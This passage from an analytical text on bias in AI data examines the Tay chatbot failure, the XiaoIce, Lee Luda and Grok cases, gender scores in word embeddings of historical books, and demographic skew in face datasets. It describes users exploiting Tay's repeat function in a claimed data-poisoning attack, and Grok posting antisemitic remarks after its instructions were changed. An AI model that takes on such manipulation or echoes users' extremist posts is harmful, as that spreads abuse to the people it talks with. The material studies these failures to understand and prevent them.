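Many of Tay's users offered a different explanation, that the sample had been representative. Neff and Nagy collected 1,000 tweets about Tay, each from a different user, posted between 23 March and 6 April 2016, and found two recurring themes. Some people treated Tay as a victim, a naive machine that held up a mirror to society, to Twitter or to the millennial generation. Others saw it as a threat and compared it to the murderous machines of science fiction. The people who described Tay as a mirror were blaming historical bias, since they assumed that Tay had sampled the public accurately and that the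 public was the problem.

Neff and Nagy reject that reading. They argue that Tay's designers never intended it as an objective picture of society and that chatbots cannot provide one. Their explanation, "symbiotic agency", is that Tay's behaviour arose from the interaction between the program and its users, and that it makes little sense to attribute it wholly to either. The study is useful evidence of users' beliefs, though the researchers selected tweets that commented on Tay's behaviour and do not report how common each theme was. It is not evidence about the mechanism, and Neff and Nagy say they did not set out to explain how or why Tay became antisocial. Yet in places they write as if the answer were known, for example when they say that Tay's learning algorithms replicated the worst racism and sexism on Twitter, which the tweets they studied cannot establish.

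### A deliberate attack

Microsoft's apology blamed an attack, and the security field has largely adopted this account. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains *ATLAS*, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems (unrelated to the multilingual study of the same name). The catalogue lists the case as "Tay Poisoning" and the attackers as "4chan Users". PromptRiskDB's *Tay Poisoning* reproduces the steps of the supposed attack, in which Tay used its conversations as training data, attackers used the repeat function to skew those data towards racist language, and Tay then produced such language unprompted in conversations with innocent users.

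This account of data poisoning is complete, and it is more specific than anything in Microsoft's apology. Its central claim is that dictated text went into the pool from which Tay composed later tweets. Exploring Possibility Space made that claim and withdrew it on the same day. A retelling in the AI Incident Database, an online archive of AI failures, supports the claim with a single example, Tay's answer about Ricky Gervais. That answer shows that Tay could produce something offensive without dictation, but it doesn't show where the material came from.

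The *ATLAS* label is also not an independent finding, because the entry draws on Microsoft's account. It names Microsoft as having reported the incident, and its references include the company's apology. MITRE also developed the catalogue's forerunner with Microsoft, which announced it in *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020). The Tay entry's creation date is the day after that announcement.

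The 4chan threads are good evidence for part of the attack story, since they show that people encouraged one another to make Tay offensive and shared what worked. But intent and coordination are not enough for data poisoning, which requires the planted material to enter the training data and change later behaviour. Making a bot repeat a sentence once abuses one of its functions without meeting that requirement.

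In both data poisoning and unrepresentative sampling, the bot learns from people who differ from its intended audience, but the two explanations attribute different motives to those people. If the hostile speakers were talking as they normally do, the developer needs a better way to choose whose speech the bot learns from. If they planted material on purpose, a better sample helps only until they adapt, so the developer also needs security measures. Both explanations of Tay assume, without published confirmation, that one user's messages affected what the bot said to another.

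### A failure that Microsoft should have foreseen

The designer Caroline Sinders, whom Neff and Nagy quote, blamed Microsoft's design the day after Tay's launch. She argued that a bot that people can teach to be racist has a design flaw, and that releasing one on Twitter, with its history of harassment, was a large oversight. Quinn wrote that engineers have failed if they don't ask how someone could use their product to hurt people. Both criticisms apply whether Tay learned from trolls, repeated their words on command, or already contained the offensive material at launch.

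The danger was also foreseeable. Neff and Nagy cite a 2001 study in which people tended to dominate computer agents and be rude to them, and a 2015 study in which people regularly swore at chatbots. Commenters on Exploring Possibility Space pointed out that chatbots of the late 1990s had similar features and that pranksters had exploited them. Microsoft had prepared for some kinds of trouble. Besides the replies about Eric Garner, Tay appears to have had a fixed response to Gamergate, an online harassment campaign in which Quinn was a target. A team that wrote rules for Gamergate could presumably have imagined people asking the bot to repeat a slur.

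Exploring Possibility Space theorizes more specifically that the repeat function was a tool left over from early development, which proper quality control would have removed. This is a guess, and the post acknowledges that its writer had no access to Tay's code or Microsoft's procedures. If the guess is right, the unnamed vulnerability in Microsoft's apology may have been just a command that someone forgot to remove.

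Of the three explanations, design failure has the best support, partly because it is a weaker claim. Microsoft conceded the main point when it took responsibility for not foreseeing the possibility. But almost any public failure looks like a design failure afterwards, and the label doesn't identify which part of the design to change. Removing the repeat function, filtering the output, starting from different public data and turning off learning would all count as better design. These changes would have had different effects, and nobody outside Microsoft knows which would have prevented the tweet about the Holocaust.

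### XiaoIce and the same idea in another country

XiaoIce appears to offer the missing comparison for Tay. Microsoft said in its apology that some 40 million people in China were using XiaoIce. Neff and Nagy give a lower figure of 20 million registered users from about the same month, and Vanian reports 15 million on the social network Weibo. XiaoIce's developers boasted that it had entered a "self-learning and self-growing loop". Neff and Nagy describe the two bots' code as functionally similar and argue that code alone therefore cannot explain Tay's collapse.

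The comparison makes it less likely that a learning chatbot inevitably turns abusive, but it can't isolate the effect of the speakers because so much else differed. XiaoIce used a different language and different source data, and it was in public use for longer. It talked with people on networks that were less public than Twitter, which gave pranksters a smaller audience, and New America notes that speech in China was more restricted. Any of these differences could explain why there were fewer reports of abuse, and so could a difference in what journalists heard about. Neff and Nagy say only that XiaoIce behaved better "by all accounts".

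### Lee Luda and a fixed store of private messages

The case of the South Korean chatbot Lee Luda comes much closer to showing that data caused a bot's behaviour. The start-up Scatter Lab released it in December 2020 in the character of a 20-year-old student, and it attracted more than 750,000 users within a month. By early January users were complaining of racist, homophobic and ableist remarks. Scatter Lab said the remarks came from the messages it had used to build the bot, which it had not fully filtered, and not from the bot's conversations with users. This account is somewhat easier to believe than Microsoft's because Scatter Lab blamed its own handling of data rather than outsiders.

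South Korea's privacy regulator then investigated where the messages came from. Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea* summarises its April 2021 findings. Scatter Lab ran two other apps to which people submitted their private conversations from the messaging service KakaoTalk. Users of one of them, Science of Love, did this to find out whether someone loved them. The company trained Lee Luda's algorithms on about 9.4 billion of these messages, from 600,000 users, without trying to delete or encrypt names, telephone numbers and addresses. It put 100 million messages from women in their twenties into a database and programmed the bot to reply by selecting one of them.

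The regulator found eight violations of privacy law. A clause about "new service development" in the apps' terms did not count as consent, because users could not have anticipated this use of their messages. Scatter Lab had also posted 1,431 messages on the code-sharing site GitHub, which revealed 22 first names and 34 locations. Yonhap's *Developer of AI chatbot service fined for massive personal data breach* (2021) puts the total penalty at 103.3 million won, or about $92,900, made up of a surcharge of 55.5 million won and a fine of 47.8 million won.

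Users then brought a class action, and on 12 June 2025 the Seoul Eastern District Court ruled in their favour, according to *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells. The court held that the company had not obtained clear, meaningful consent. It rejected the arguments that Scatter Lab had sufficiently disguised people's identities and that training the bot was scientific research, which would have been exempt from the consent requirement. *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit* (Lee, 2025) reports that the court awarded affected users between 100,000 and 400,000 won each and that Scatter Lab had appealed by mid-July.

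These proceedings concerned privacy, and neither the regulator nor the court tried to explain the abusive remarks. They did establish how text got from the data into the replies, which has not been established for Tay. The bot answered with stored messages, so an abusive answer was something a person had once typed, and the bot could give it without learning from live users.

Scatter Lab deliberately and successfully matched the response database to the age and sex of its character, but the database was still unrepresentative. Its messages came from people whose conversations had ended up in an app about relationships, and who had been writing to partners and friends. A remark between two people who know each other can be a joke, a quotation or a real expression of contempt, and its meaning changes when a program sends it to a stranger. Adding more messages by women in their twenties from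 the same source would not have removed the mismatch, because the situation differed as well as the people.

### Grok and the posts it was reading

The case of Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, involved no retraining, if the company's explanation is correct. In July 2025 Grok's account on X (formerly Twitter) posted antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler. xAI apologised and blamed a code update that had been active for 16 hours. According to the company, the update had restored old instructions, including one to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering, and this made the bot susceptible to extremist posts by users. xAI said the fault was independent of the underlying language model.

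On this account, the posts that corrupted Tay's replies were not training data. A modern language model takes the conversation as input and can imitate it without any lasting change to the model. A chatbot can therefore imitate a platform's worst posts within hours without learning from them, so the speed at which Tay's replies changed is poor evidence that it had learned.

The historian Angus Johnston disputed xAI's explanation, saying that in one of the most widely shared examples Grok had introduced the antisemitism itself, in a thread with no earlier bigoted post to echo. Days before the episode, xAI had added a public instruction that Grok should not shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and it removed that line as the scandal broke. A deliberate change of tone would be a different cause from the accidental update that xAI blamed. Even if the update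 did set off the episode, instructions can only draw out what a model is able to produce, so xAI's account does not establish how much Grok's training data contributed.

### What a case report can establish

A well-documented case can refute a general claim by proving that something is possible. Lee Luda shows that a chatbot can turn abusive without live users corrupting it. Tay shows that filtering, user studies and stress tests, at least as Microsoft used them, did not guarantee acceptable behaviour in public. Cases can also establish responsibility, since a developer's statements and a regulator's findings show what a company did and could have known.

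Case reports are much less informative about how often such failures occur. The tweets that made Tay famous are an unrepresentative sample, because people took screenshots of the worst ones. Five hundred offensive tweets would fill many articles but make up only about 0.5% of Tay's output. Archives of AI incidents have the same defect on a larger scale, since a chatbot that ran for a year without incident would not appear in them.

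A case report also lacks a comparison in which only the data differ. To find out whether the people who talked to Tay caused its behaviour, someone would have had to run an identical copy of the bot with different speakers, or with learning switched off, and ask both copies the same questions. Laboratory studies that train chatbots on abusive dialogue can make this kind of comparison, though on systems other than Tay.

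## Measurements of women's work in historical texts

Anyone can download word counts from millions of old books, whereas nobody outside Microsoft can examine the text behind Tay. National censuses also provide an independent count for comparison, which the two collections of biographies lacked. Books and censuses agree loosely about which jobs were women's jobs, but it is harder to establish how well either matches the work women actually did.

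### From neighbouring words to a gender score

Most of these comparisons use word embeddings, which are numbers that stand for words. A program can learn them by filling gaps in sentences. *Speciesism in everyday language* gives the example of removing "knife" from "please put the knife on the table" and having the program predict the missing word from its neighbours. After each guess, the program adjusts the numbers to make the right answer a little more likely. Words that fit the same gaps, such as "nurse" and "midwife" in "the ___ helped to deliver the baby", end up with similar numbers.

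Researchers treat each word's numbers, often about 300 of them, as the coordinates of a point. In a simplified example with two numbers per word, "he" is at (1, 0), "she" is at (0, 1) and "nurse" is at (0.6, 0.8). The distance from "nurse" to "she" is √(0.6² + 0.2²), or 0.63, and the distance from "nurse" to "he" is √(0.4² + 0.8²), or 0.89. A word's gender score is its distance from "he" minus its distance from "she". "Nurse" scores +0.26, so it is more closely associated with women. If "engineer" is at (0.8, 0.6), the distances swap and its score is −0.26. A word equally far from "he" and "she" has a score of zero.

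A gender score reflects the words that appear near an occupation's name, which are only indirect evidence of who held the job. *Sexist textbooks*, a study of 1,255 schoolbooks from 34 countries, notes a problem with the simpler method of counting gendered words that share a sentence with an occupation. "He went to the doctor" links a man to the word "doctor" without giving the doctor's sex. Embeddings draw on wider patterns than a single sentence, but they also learn from sentences like that one.

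### A century of American English

Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues made the best-known comparison of such scores with employment in *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes* (2018). They used an existing embedding trained on about 100 billion words of Google News for the present day, and nine older ones for the past, one for each decade from the 1910s to the 1990s. Other researchers had trained those nine on Google Books and the Corpus of Historical American English (COHA). Garg and colleagues averaged 20 words for each sex, half of them family terms such as "daughter" and "uncle", instead of using only "he" and "she".

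The census figures came from a research collection that assigns every worker since 1910 to the occupational categories of 1950, so that decades can be compared. Garg and colleagues matched those categories to single words by hand. They matched both chemical and electrical engineers to "engineer", and chemists to both "chemist" and "scientist". They left out titles that already indicate a sex, such as "fireman".

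In the Google News embedding, the scores of 66 occupations rose with the share of their workers who were women in 2015. A straight line accounts for about half the variation in the scores (r² = 0.499). The correlation is the square root of this, about 0.71, but *Using word embeddings to investigate cultural biases* mistakenly gives it as 0.50. According to Garg and colleagues' regression table, the expected score is about 0.035 higher for an occupation that is three quarters female than for one that is evenly split.

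The fit was weaker in the historical embeddings, though still clearly better than chance in every decade. Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017), in the preprint of the same title, give the figures decade by decade. The table sets them beside women's typical share of the listed occupations, calculated from the preprint's regressions. (It is an average of log-odds converted back into a percentage, so it runs lower than an ordinary average.)

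| Decade | Women's typical share of an occupation | Fit between score and share (r²) |
|---|---|---|
| 1910 | 8% | 0.27 |
| 1920 | 10% | 0.30 |
| 1930 | 11% | 0.28 |
| 1940 | 9% | 0.21 |
| 1950 | 14% | 0.13 |
| 1960 | 17% | 0.24 |
| 1970 | 20% | 0.14 |
| 1980 | 27% | 0.18 |
| 1990 | 32% | 0.11 |

The fit fell because occupations came to differ much less in their share of women, which left less variation to predict. The lower fit does not mean that books became a worse guide to employment, since the typical squared error in predicting women's share from the score also fell, from 4.73 in 1910 to 1.94 in 1990.

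The average score leaned towards men in every decade, but it moved steadily closer to zero from the 1950s to the 1990s as women's share of the occupations grew. Garg and colleagues also found that a given score corresponded to roughly the same share of women in every decade. A single line fitted to all nine decades had an r² of 0.236, compared with 0.298 when they allowed each decade its own level.

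The scores are an imprecise guide to the share of women in any one job. The preprint translates a score of −0.05 into a workforce that is about 12% female. Judging by the scatter around its combined line, about two thirds of the occupations with that score would have had workforces between 3% and 53% female. A historian could use the scores to rank a long list of occupations approximately, but not to estimate how many women worked as bakers in 1930, for example.

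The two versions of the study also disagree about occupations that men and women held in equal numbers. The preprint reported no measurable lean for these jobs, while the published article reported that they were closer to the words for men in every decade. Both results can be true of the same data because the preprint predicted women's share from the score, and the article predicted the score from women's share. When two quantities are only loosely related, the best prediction of either one stays near its own average, so the two calculations produce different lines. Reversing the preprint's calculation to predict the score from women's share gives an evenly split occupation a score of about −0.04, close to the average of about −0.05 for all occupations. The lean may come from a habit of writing about men, but errors in the census shares would also produce it by flattening the line.

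### Beliefs about jobs

Garg and colleagues suspected that the scores also reflected beliefs about jobs, and they tested this on the Google News embedding. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, had rated how strongly people associate various occupations with men or women. For occupations with both ratings and census figures, the ratings fitted the scores better (r² = 0.655) than women's share of the workforce did (r² = 0.452). Where a score leaned further towards women than employment would predict, the rating usually did too (the two discrepancies had a correlation of 0.81). In the preprint's version of the test, women's share of the workforce had no detectable effect once the ratings were included.

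This suggests that news text follows common beliefs about jobs more closely than it follows employment. The raters were Americans living in the 2010s and may not have been typical even of their own country, so the result may differ for historical books. Garg and colleagues propose using embeddings to recover old stereotypes because nobody can recruit raters from 1910. But if the scores measure stereotypes, they are a poorer measure of who did the work.

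The preprint's lists of the most gendered occupations are an imperfect guide to who held those jobs. "Nurse" was the occupation closest to the words for women in all nine decades, and "architect" was among the ten closest to the words for men in all nine. But the women's list for 1920 also includes "doctor", "dentist" and "mechanic", jobs that few women held at the time. The first two may be there because books described women as patients. In the Google News embedding, "secretary" heads the list of occupations that lean further towards men than their workforces would predict, probably because newspapers often write about secretaries of state.

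The choice of occupations also matters, because the study tests how books treated a set of mostly male occupations. The list includes "auctioneer", "geologist" and "bailiff", along with "retired" and "student", which are not occupations. It omits "servant", "dressmaker", "laundress" and "typist". Domestic service was the largest source of paid work for American women in the early twentieth century, so the comparison misses much of women's paid work in the first decades it covers.

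### Modern web text and two centuries of books

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, reported a much closer fit for the present day. They used an embedding trained on Common Crawl, a collection of web pages containing 840 billion words and other symbols. They scored 50 occupations by similarity to eight female and eight male words, and compared the scores with official American figures for 2015. The correlation was 0.90 (r² = 0.81).

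Garg and colleagues also tested an embedding trained on Common Crawl, which gave an r² of only 0.127 for their occupations, and one trained on Wikipedia and news agency reports, which gave 0.085. The two Common Crawl tests used much the same text, so the difference between them must come largely from the choice of occupations and the way of scoring them. Caliskan and colleagues' list includes "receptionist", "hairdresser", "plumber" and "electrician", jobs whose workforces are heavily skewed towards one sex, and such jobs tend to raise a correlation. They also dropped job titles they could not reduce to a single word. Their correlation of 0.90 therefore describes those 50 words under that formula and does not measure how accurate web text is about women's work in general.

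Caliskan and colleagues call associations of this kind "veridical" when they match the facts, and they take the occupation result as evidence that text contains information about the world as well as prejudice. They also say that the writing in such collections is "not representative of any one population". These claims are compatible, because writers who are a badly skewed sample of the population can still know that most plumbers are men.

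Charlesworth, Caliskan and Banaji (2022), in *Historical representations of social groups across 200 years of word embeddings*, extended the period back to 1800, using 850 billion words from Google Books. They traced the associations of 14 social groups, including "man" and "woman", with 14,000 words, 600 of them personality traits. At least half of the words most closely associated with a group changed from one decade to the next, but the average pleasantness of those words mostly stayed the same. The finding is only indirectly relevant to women's work, because the study measured how groups were described and did not compare those descriptions with employment. Still, a change in vocabulary does not necessarily mean a change in attitude, since a group can acquire new stereotypes that are about as flattering or unflattering as the old ones.

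### The composition of Google Books

Charlesworth and colleagues drew all their text from Google Books, and Garg and colleagues drew part of theirs from it. Meng's identity implies that the collection's enormous size does not by itself correct for selection. Pechenick, Danforth and Dodds (2015) examined this selection in *Characterizing the Google Books corpus*. Google digitised about 15 million books, largely from university libraries, and the first public dataset contained the 5 million with the best scans and publication records. A second version, released in 2012, contained 8 million.

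The collection includes each book once, apart from reprints and new editions, so a widely read novel counts no more than an obscure one. An author's influence on the data therefore depends on how much they published. Upton Sinclair published 11 novels about a character called Lanny Budd between 1940 and 1953, so "Lanny" appears more often than "Hitler" in the English fiction data for most of the Second World War.

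Scientific and technical writing grew as a share of the collection throughout the twentieth century, which is a larger problem for studies of change. Pechenick and colleagues show this growth by comparing "Figure" with "figure". Scientific papers capitalise the word when they refer to a diagram, and in the 1960s the capitalised form overtook the lowercase one in the English data. Between the 1950s and the 1980s, the symbols whose frequency changed most were the two parentheses, which fits a growing number of citations. Even the first version of the fiction dataset contained a lot of medical writing, and only the second was largely free of the problem.

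A growing share of technical prose could shift gender scores without any change in women's work or in anyone's opinion of it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every 1,000 mentions of "chemist" in 1950 have 90 uses of "he" nearby and 10 of "she", a difference of 80. By 1980, half the mentions come from technical papers that use neither pronoun, and the other half have the same mix as before. Every 1,000 mentions now have 45 uses of "he" and 5 of "she", so the difference has halved to 40. An embedding learns from the same contexts, though not simply by counting pronouns, so its gender score for "chemist" would probably drift towards zero.

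Pechenick and colleagues ask how much of any gender shift in the books comes from popular writing and how much from changing scientific norms. Their figures show that "she" became more common in the last decades of the century in both the full English data and the cleaner fiction data. The rise was steeper in fiction, where scientific papers cannot explain it. But "she" may have become more common for reasons other than a change in women's employment, including a change in who was writing.

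Garg and colleagues respond to such worries by saying that the makers of their historical embeddings took special care to avoid selection bias, and that COHA balances genres across decades. How much this balancing helps depends on how COHA was mixed with Google Books. *Mechanisms upholding the persistence of stigma across 100 years of historical text* puts COHA at about 410 million words and Google Books at about 850 billion, so COHA would supply about one word in 2,000 if the two were simply merged.

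### Who wrote the novels

Fiction is the cleaner part of the collection, but the mix of men and women writing it also changed. In *The Transformation of Gender in English-Language Fiction*, Underwood, Bamman and Lee (2018) studied roughly 100,000 works of fiction in a digital library built from university collections. Women wrote about half of the titles published around 1850 but only about a quarter of those published around 1950, after which their share recovered. University libraries may have bought fewer books in the popular genres where women were prominent, so the researchers also checked listings in the trade magazine *Publishers Weekly* and found a similar decline.

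Female characters received nearly half of the description and action in novels by women, but only between a quarter and a third in novels by men. Taking 50% and 30% as round figures, the fall in women's share of authorship would by itself reduce female characters' overall share from 40% to 35%. This effect is modest, but it could be larger for particular subjects, such as paid work inside the home, if men seldom wrote about them.

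The recovery in women's authorship overlaps with the decades when Garg and colleagues' average score moved towards women. Over the same period, women entered more occupations, technical writing expanded and many writers adopted inclusive language. Garg and colleagues' scores for adjectives changed most sharply between the 1960s and the 1970s, at the height of the American women's movement. With only nine data points and several trends moving together, a match in timing cannot show which trend moved the score. Comparing occupations within a single decade gives better evidence, because a change that affects all the books alike would not by itself put "nurse" at one end and "architect" at the other.

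### The census as a yardstick

All these tests treat the census as correct, but it often misrecorded women's work. Folbre and Abel (1989), in *Women's Work and Women's Households*, argued that American census officials expected a household to have one male breadwinner and recorded women accordingly. Officials often listed wives who took in boarders, sewed for money at home or worked on the family farm as having no occupation. The 1870 census instructions reserved the word "housekeeper" for women who received wages. A woman who ran her own family's household was "keeping house", which did not count as gainful work.

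Small changes in the census instructions could produce large changes in the number of women recorded as working. In 1910, the first year in Garg and colleagues' comparison, enumerators were supposed to list a woman as a farm labourer if she regularly did outdoor work on the home farm, even without pay. The count of women in agriculture rose from about 1.0 million in 1900 to 1.8 million in 1910. In 1920 the instructions required her to do such work "regularly and most of the time", and the count fell to 1.1 million. The wording may not explain the whole fall, because the 1920 census took place in January instead of April, when there was less farm work to do in January. Still, it is unlikely that 800,000 women took up farming by 1910 and that most of them had given it up by 1920.

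European censuses had similar faults. *Off the Record* (Humphries and Sarasúa, 2012) reviews research that reconstructs women's work from other sources, such as employers' accounts and household records. These sources often show far more women working than the censuses do. The censuses mostly missed women's work in farming, family businesses and production at home, where no wage or job title identified them as workers.

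Census counts are more reliable for the occupations on Garg and colleagues' list than for women's work in general, but only because the list leaves out most of the work that censuses missed. An enumerator was less likely to overlook a woman who worked as a librarian or a nurse than one who milked her husband's cows. Even on this list, the counts for "farmer" and "laborer" remain doubtful, as do those for trades such as baking and tailoring, which families often practiced together.

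Official sources could also misdescribe the jobs they recorded. The US Department of Labor's *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* catalogued thousands of jobs, and employment offices used it to match people to vacancies. Its third edition, from 1965, gave each job three digits for the complexity of its work with data, people and things, with higher digits meaning less complexity. Witt and Naherny (1975) called their critique *Women's Work: Up from 878* after one of the lowest ratings, which the dictionary gave to foster mothers and nursery school teachers. The code meant that a job involved serving people and had no significant involvement with data or things.

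The dictionary's fourth edition had already changed some of the ratings by 1980, when the National Academy of Sciences examined the charge of sex bias in its review of the dictionary, *Work, Jobs, and Occupations*. The problem with the ratings is an example of measurement bias in Suresh and Guttag's framework, and a count of workers would not have revealed it. A training dataset could include every nursery school teacher in the country, in the right proportion, and still teach a system that the job requires almost no skill.

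### Why agreement does not prove accuracy

A match between books and census would be strong evidence for both if their errors were independent. Two witnesses who have never met are unlikely to invent the same detail. But novelists, journalists and census enumerators belonged to the same society and shared many of its ideas about what counted as work and who counted as a worker. They could easily make the same mistake, as in this invented example:

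| Occupation | Women's true share | Share in the census | Share in books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farm work | 40% | 5% | 5% |
| Shopkeeping | 30% | 20% | 20% |
| Weaving | 60% | 50% | 50% |

The census and the books agree perfectly, with a correlation of 1. Both understate women's share of every occupation and wrongly rank farm work below shopkeeping. Each source still has a correlation of 0.79 with the true shares, so even a researcher who knew those shares might call the sources fairly good after looking only at the correlation. Correlation doesn't change if every figure is too low by the same amount or proportion.

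Garg and colleagues acknowledge that the published writing of 1910 may not reflect popular attitudes of the time. They describe the census match as a positive control, a check that the method picks up something meaningful, but add that this control is limited because census proportions do not fully capture how people associated jobs with groups. In slides on *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* for a Princeton reading group, Tian (2019) asks whether the match between scores and employment is validation or a way to detect which occupations attract stereotypes. Tian also asks who wrote the historical texts.

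A fit of this size in all nine decades makes it very unlikely that the scores are noise or that books had no connection with employment as officials saw it. To learn more, researchers need a source whose errors have different causes. An employer's wage book is a good candidate because the clerk had to record everyone the firm paid, whatever anyone thought about women's proper place. It would still miss unpaid work, so it could correct the figures for a mill or a large farm but not for a family smallholding.

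### Historical bias, selection bias and the overlap

Some of the skew in old texts is historical bias. Law schools, engineering firms and governments excluded women, so even a perfect sample of American writing from 1910 would associate "lawyer" and "judge" with men. The stable positions of "nurse" and "architect" largely reflect real divisions of labour. The r² of 0.236 measures how closely two imperfect records correlate, so it should not be taken as the size of this historical component. Errors in either record would lower it, while errors shared by both would raise it.

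Some of the skew also comes from how books entered the collection. University libraries supplied most of them, each title counts about once, and technical writing takes up a growing share. This is selection bias if the target population is the English that people read. To test whether it affects the gender scores, researchers can restrict the data to the cleaner fiction set, weight books by sales where figures survive, or add newspapers and magazines. If a score stays the same across these samples, it is less likely to result from which books the libraries held.

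The fall in women's share of published titles is harder to classify, because whether it counts as bias depends on the target population. If the target is published fiction, the fall really happened and an accurate sample should reproduce it. If the target is the working lives of the whole population, the fall is selection bias, because the people best placed to describe women's work became less likely to be published. Women's exclusion from occupations and from authorship also had some of the same causes, such as unequal education and the demands of running a household. No calculation on the surviving books can show exactly how much of the result comes from each kind of exclusion.

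Historical texts may omit work that people did not regard as an occupation. A farmer's wife who kept the dairy accounts may have no job title in the census and no mention in a novel. Reweighting the texts cannot supply descriptions that nobody wrote. Unpublished diaries, letters and court testimony can fill some of the gaps, but they are also selective, since a diary exists today only if its writer was literate and somebody kept it.

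## Counts of who appears in face datasets

Most face datasets came with no record of skin colour or race, so later researchers had to judge both from the pictures. They found that the best-known collections contain mostly lighter-skinned people and usually more men than women. The size of the imbalance they measured depends on whether they counted images or people, and on where they drew the line between groups.

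### News photographs and Labeled Faces in the Wild

For years the standard test of face recognition was Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a set of 13,233 images of 5,749 people. Huang, Ramesh and colleagues, who introduced it in *Labeled Faces in the Wild* (2007), wanted the ordinary variety of pose, expression and clothing that laboratory portraits lacked. They started with news photographs and captions that researchers at Berkeley had already collected from the web. They ran a face detector, a program that locates faces in pictures, and deleted its mistakes by hand. Then they removed duplicates and any face they couldn't name from the caption or general knowledge. The dataset therefore includes only people who appeared in news photographs, whose faces the detector found, and whom the compilers could identify.

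In 2014 Hu Han and Anil Jain counted who was in it. Buolamwini (2017), in *Gender Shades*, a master's thesis, reproduces their table. Men appear in 77.5% of the images and white people in 83.5%, while 8.5% show Black people and 8.0% Asian people. The table also allows a calculation that is rarely quoted, the share of women at each age:

| Age group | Images | Share showing women |
|---|---|---|
| 0–20 | 209 | 55% |
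| 21–40 | 4,186 | 40% |
| 41–60 | 6,032 | 17% |
| 61 and over | 2,806 | 6% |

The most likely reason is that older people appeared in the news mostly because they held political or business power, and few of them were women. A developer who tried to fix the shortage of women by collecting more news photographs would therefore get mostly younger women alongside older men, replacing the gender imbalance with an age gap between women and men.

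These are shares of images, not of people. According to a copy of the dataset's documentation, *Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW)*, 530 of the images show George W. Bush, almost half the number that show Black people. Counting Bush once would lower men's share by only one percentage point, to 76.6%. But 4,069 people appear in a single image and others in dozens, so the shares among people could differ from the published ones.

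In 2007, LFW's creators acknowledged that news pictures have biases, giving lighting and camera angle as examples, but described the range of races as broad. On the project's website, *Labeled Faces in the Wild Home*, they now warn that LFW has few children, no babies, relatively few women and little or no representation of many ethnicities. Both descriptions can be accurate, since a dataset can include a broad range of races but few people from some of them.

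### Skin type in IJB-A and Adience

The American intelligence research agency IARPA released IJB-A in 2015 as a more geographically diverse set for testing face detection and recognition. It consists of public figures. Adience is a test set for age and gender classification, and its pictures came from ordinary people's albums on the photo-sharing site Flickr. Buolamwini's thesis gives a breakdown of both by skin type and gender, based on one image of each person:

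| Group | IJB-A (500 people) | Adience (2,194 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Lighter-skinned men | 59.4% | 41.6% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 20.2% | 44.6% |
| Darker-skinned men | 16.0% | 6.4% |
| Darker-skinned women | 4.4% | 7.4% |

Lighter-skinned people make up 79.6% of IJB-A and 86.2% of Adience, figures that *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) made widely known. Adience's creators aimed for equal numbers of women and men and ended up with slightly more women, but the dataset has an even smaller share of darker-skinned people than IJB-A. Its photos come from Flickr, and Buolamwini suggests that the site's users at the time may have been a fairly homogeneous group who photographed their family and friends. IJB-A covers many countries, but its subjects are public figures, who are mostly men, and the international media photograph some countries' public figures far more than others'.

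### Face detectors as a second selection

Adience's compilers, like LFW's, used a detector to find the faces. If detectors miss darker-skinned faces more often, as Buolamwini suspects, they exclude people who were in the original source. In an invented example, if 20% of the people in a set of photographs have darker skin, and a detector finds 95% of lighter faces and 85% of darker ones, the share of darker-skinned people in the dataset falls from 20% to 18.3%. This loss is modest but hard to notice, because the finished dataset has no record of the missing faces. It could also accumulate, since developers train new detectors on images that older detectors selected.

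IJB-A's compilers selected images without a face detector to limit the bias that detectors can introduce, yet four fifths of the people in the dataset are lighter-skinned. The choice of public figures was enough to produce a large skew.

Detectors also differ in which people they favour. Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025), in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, tested several on a varied set of photographs. RetinaFace did worst on a group of men of African ancestry, while MTCNN did worst on a group of men of European ancestry. (The researchers grouped people by pronoun, so "men" here means people who use "he".) Detectors were generally more accurate for women, in RetinaFace's case partly because it had trouble with bald heads. Detectors' effect on the camera angles in a dataset is better established. LFW's creators reported that their detector left them with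 few faces seen from the side, from above or from below.

### Search engines and the large training sets

LFW, IJB-A and Adience are mainly test sets, which researchers use to measure finished systems. The networks that came to dominate face recognition in the 2010s needed far more pictures for training, and developers got many of them from search engines. Microsoft built MS-Celeb-1M (2016), which contained about 10 million images of about 100,000 people, by searching the web for celebrities' names. Researchers at Oxford used Google image searches for public figures to build VGGFace2 (2018), which has 3.3 million images of 9,131 people.

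Using a search engine adds another selection effect, because it returns the most prominent pictures of people who are already prominent. VGGFace2 has an average of about 360 images per person, so someone with only a dozen photographs online could not have been included. About 59% of its subjects are men, which is much closer to parity than in LFW. Race was less balanced. "Racial Faces in-the-Wild", a 2019 paper that introduced a race-balanced test set, put white people at about three quarters of both MS-Celeb-1M and VGGFace2.

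Companies mostly trained their commercial systems on pictures from outside LFW, although critics sometimes cite LFW's composition as the reason those systems make mistakes. Facebook trained its DeepFace system on 4.4 million images of its own before testing it on LFW, where it scored 97.35%. Google used over 100 million and reached 99.63%. By 2014 outside training data had become so common that Huang and Learned-Miller (2014) wrote new rules for comparing results on LFW fairly. Nech and Kemelmacher-Shlizerman (2017) created a benchmark in which everyone had to train on the same 4.7 million photographs, whereas a contest based on MS-Celeb-1M also allowed private data. An outsider who doesn't know what was in a company's private collection can't tell whether its training data were skewed or whether any skew caused its system's errors.

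### How a skewed test set hides a skewed system

Evaluation bias from a skewed test set can lead a developer to choose a system that fails a small group, although it doesn't make a system worse at recognising anyone. The next table gives invented error rates for two systems and averages them first with IJB-A's proportions and then with equal groups.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Lighter-skinned men | 1% | 2% |
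| Lighter-skinned women | 5% | 6% |
| Darker-skinned men | 5% | 6% |
| Darker-skinned women | 30% | 10% |
| Average with IJB-A's proportions | 3.7% | 3.8% |
| Average with equal groups | 10.3% | 6.0% |

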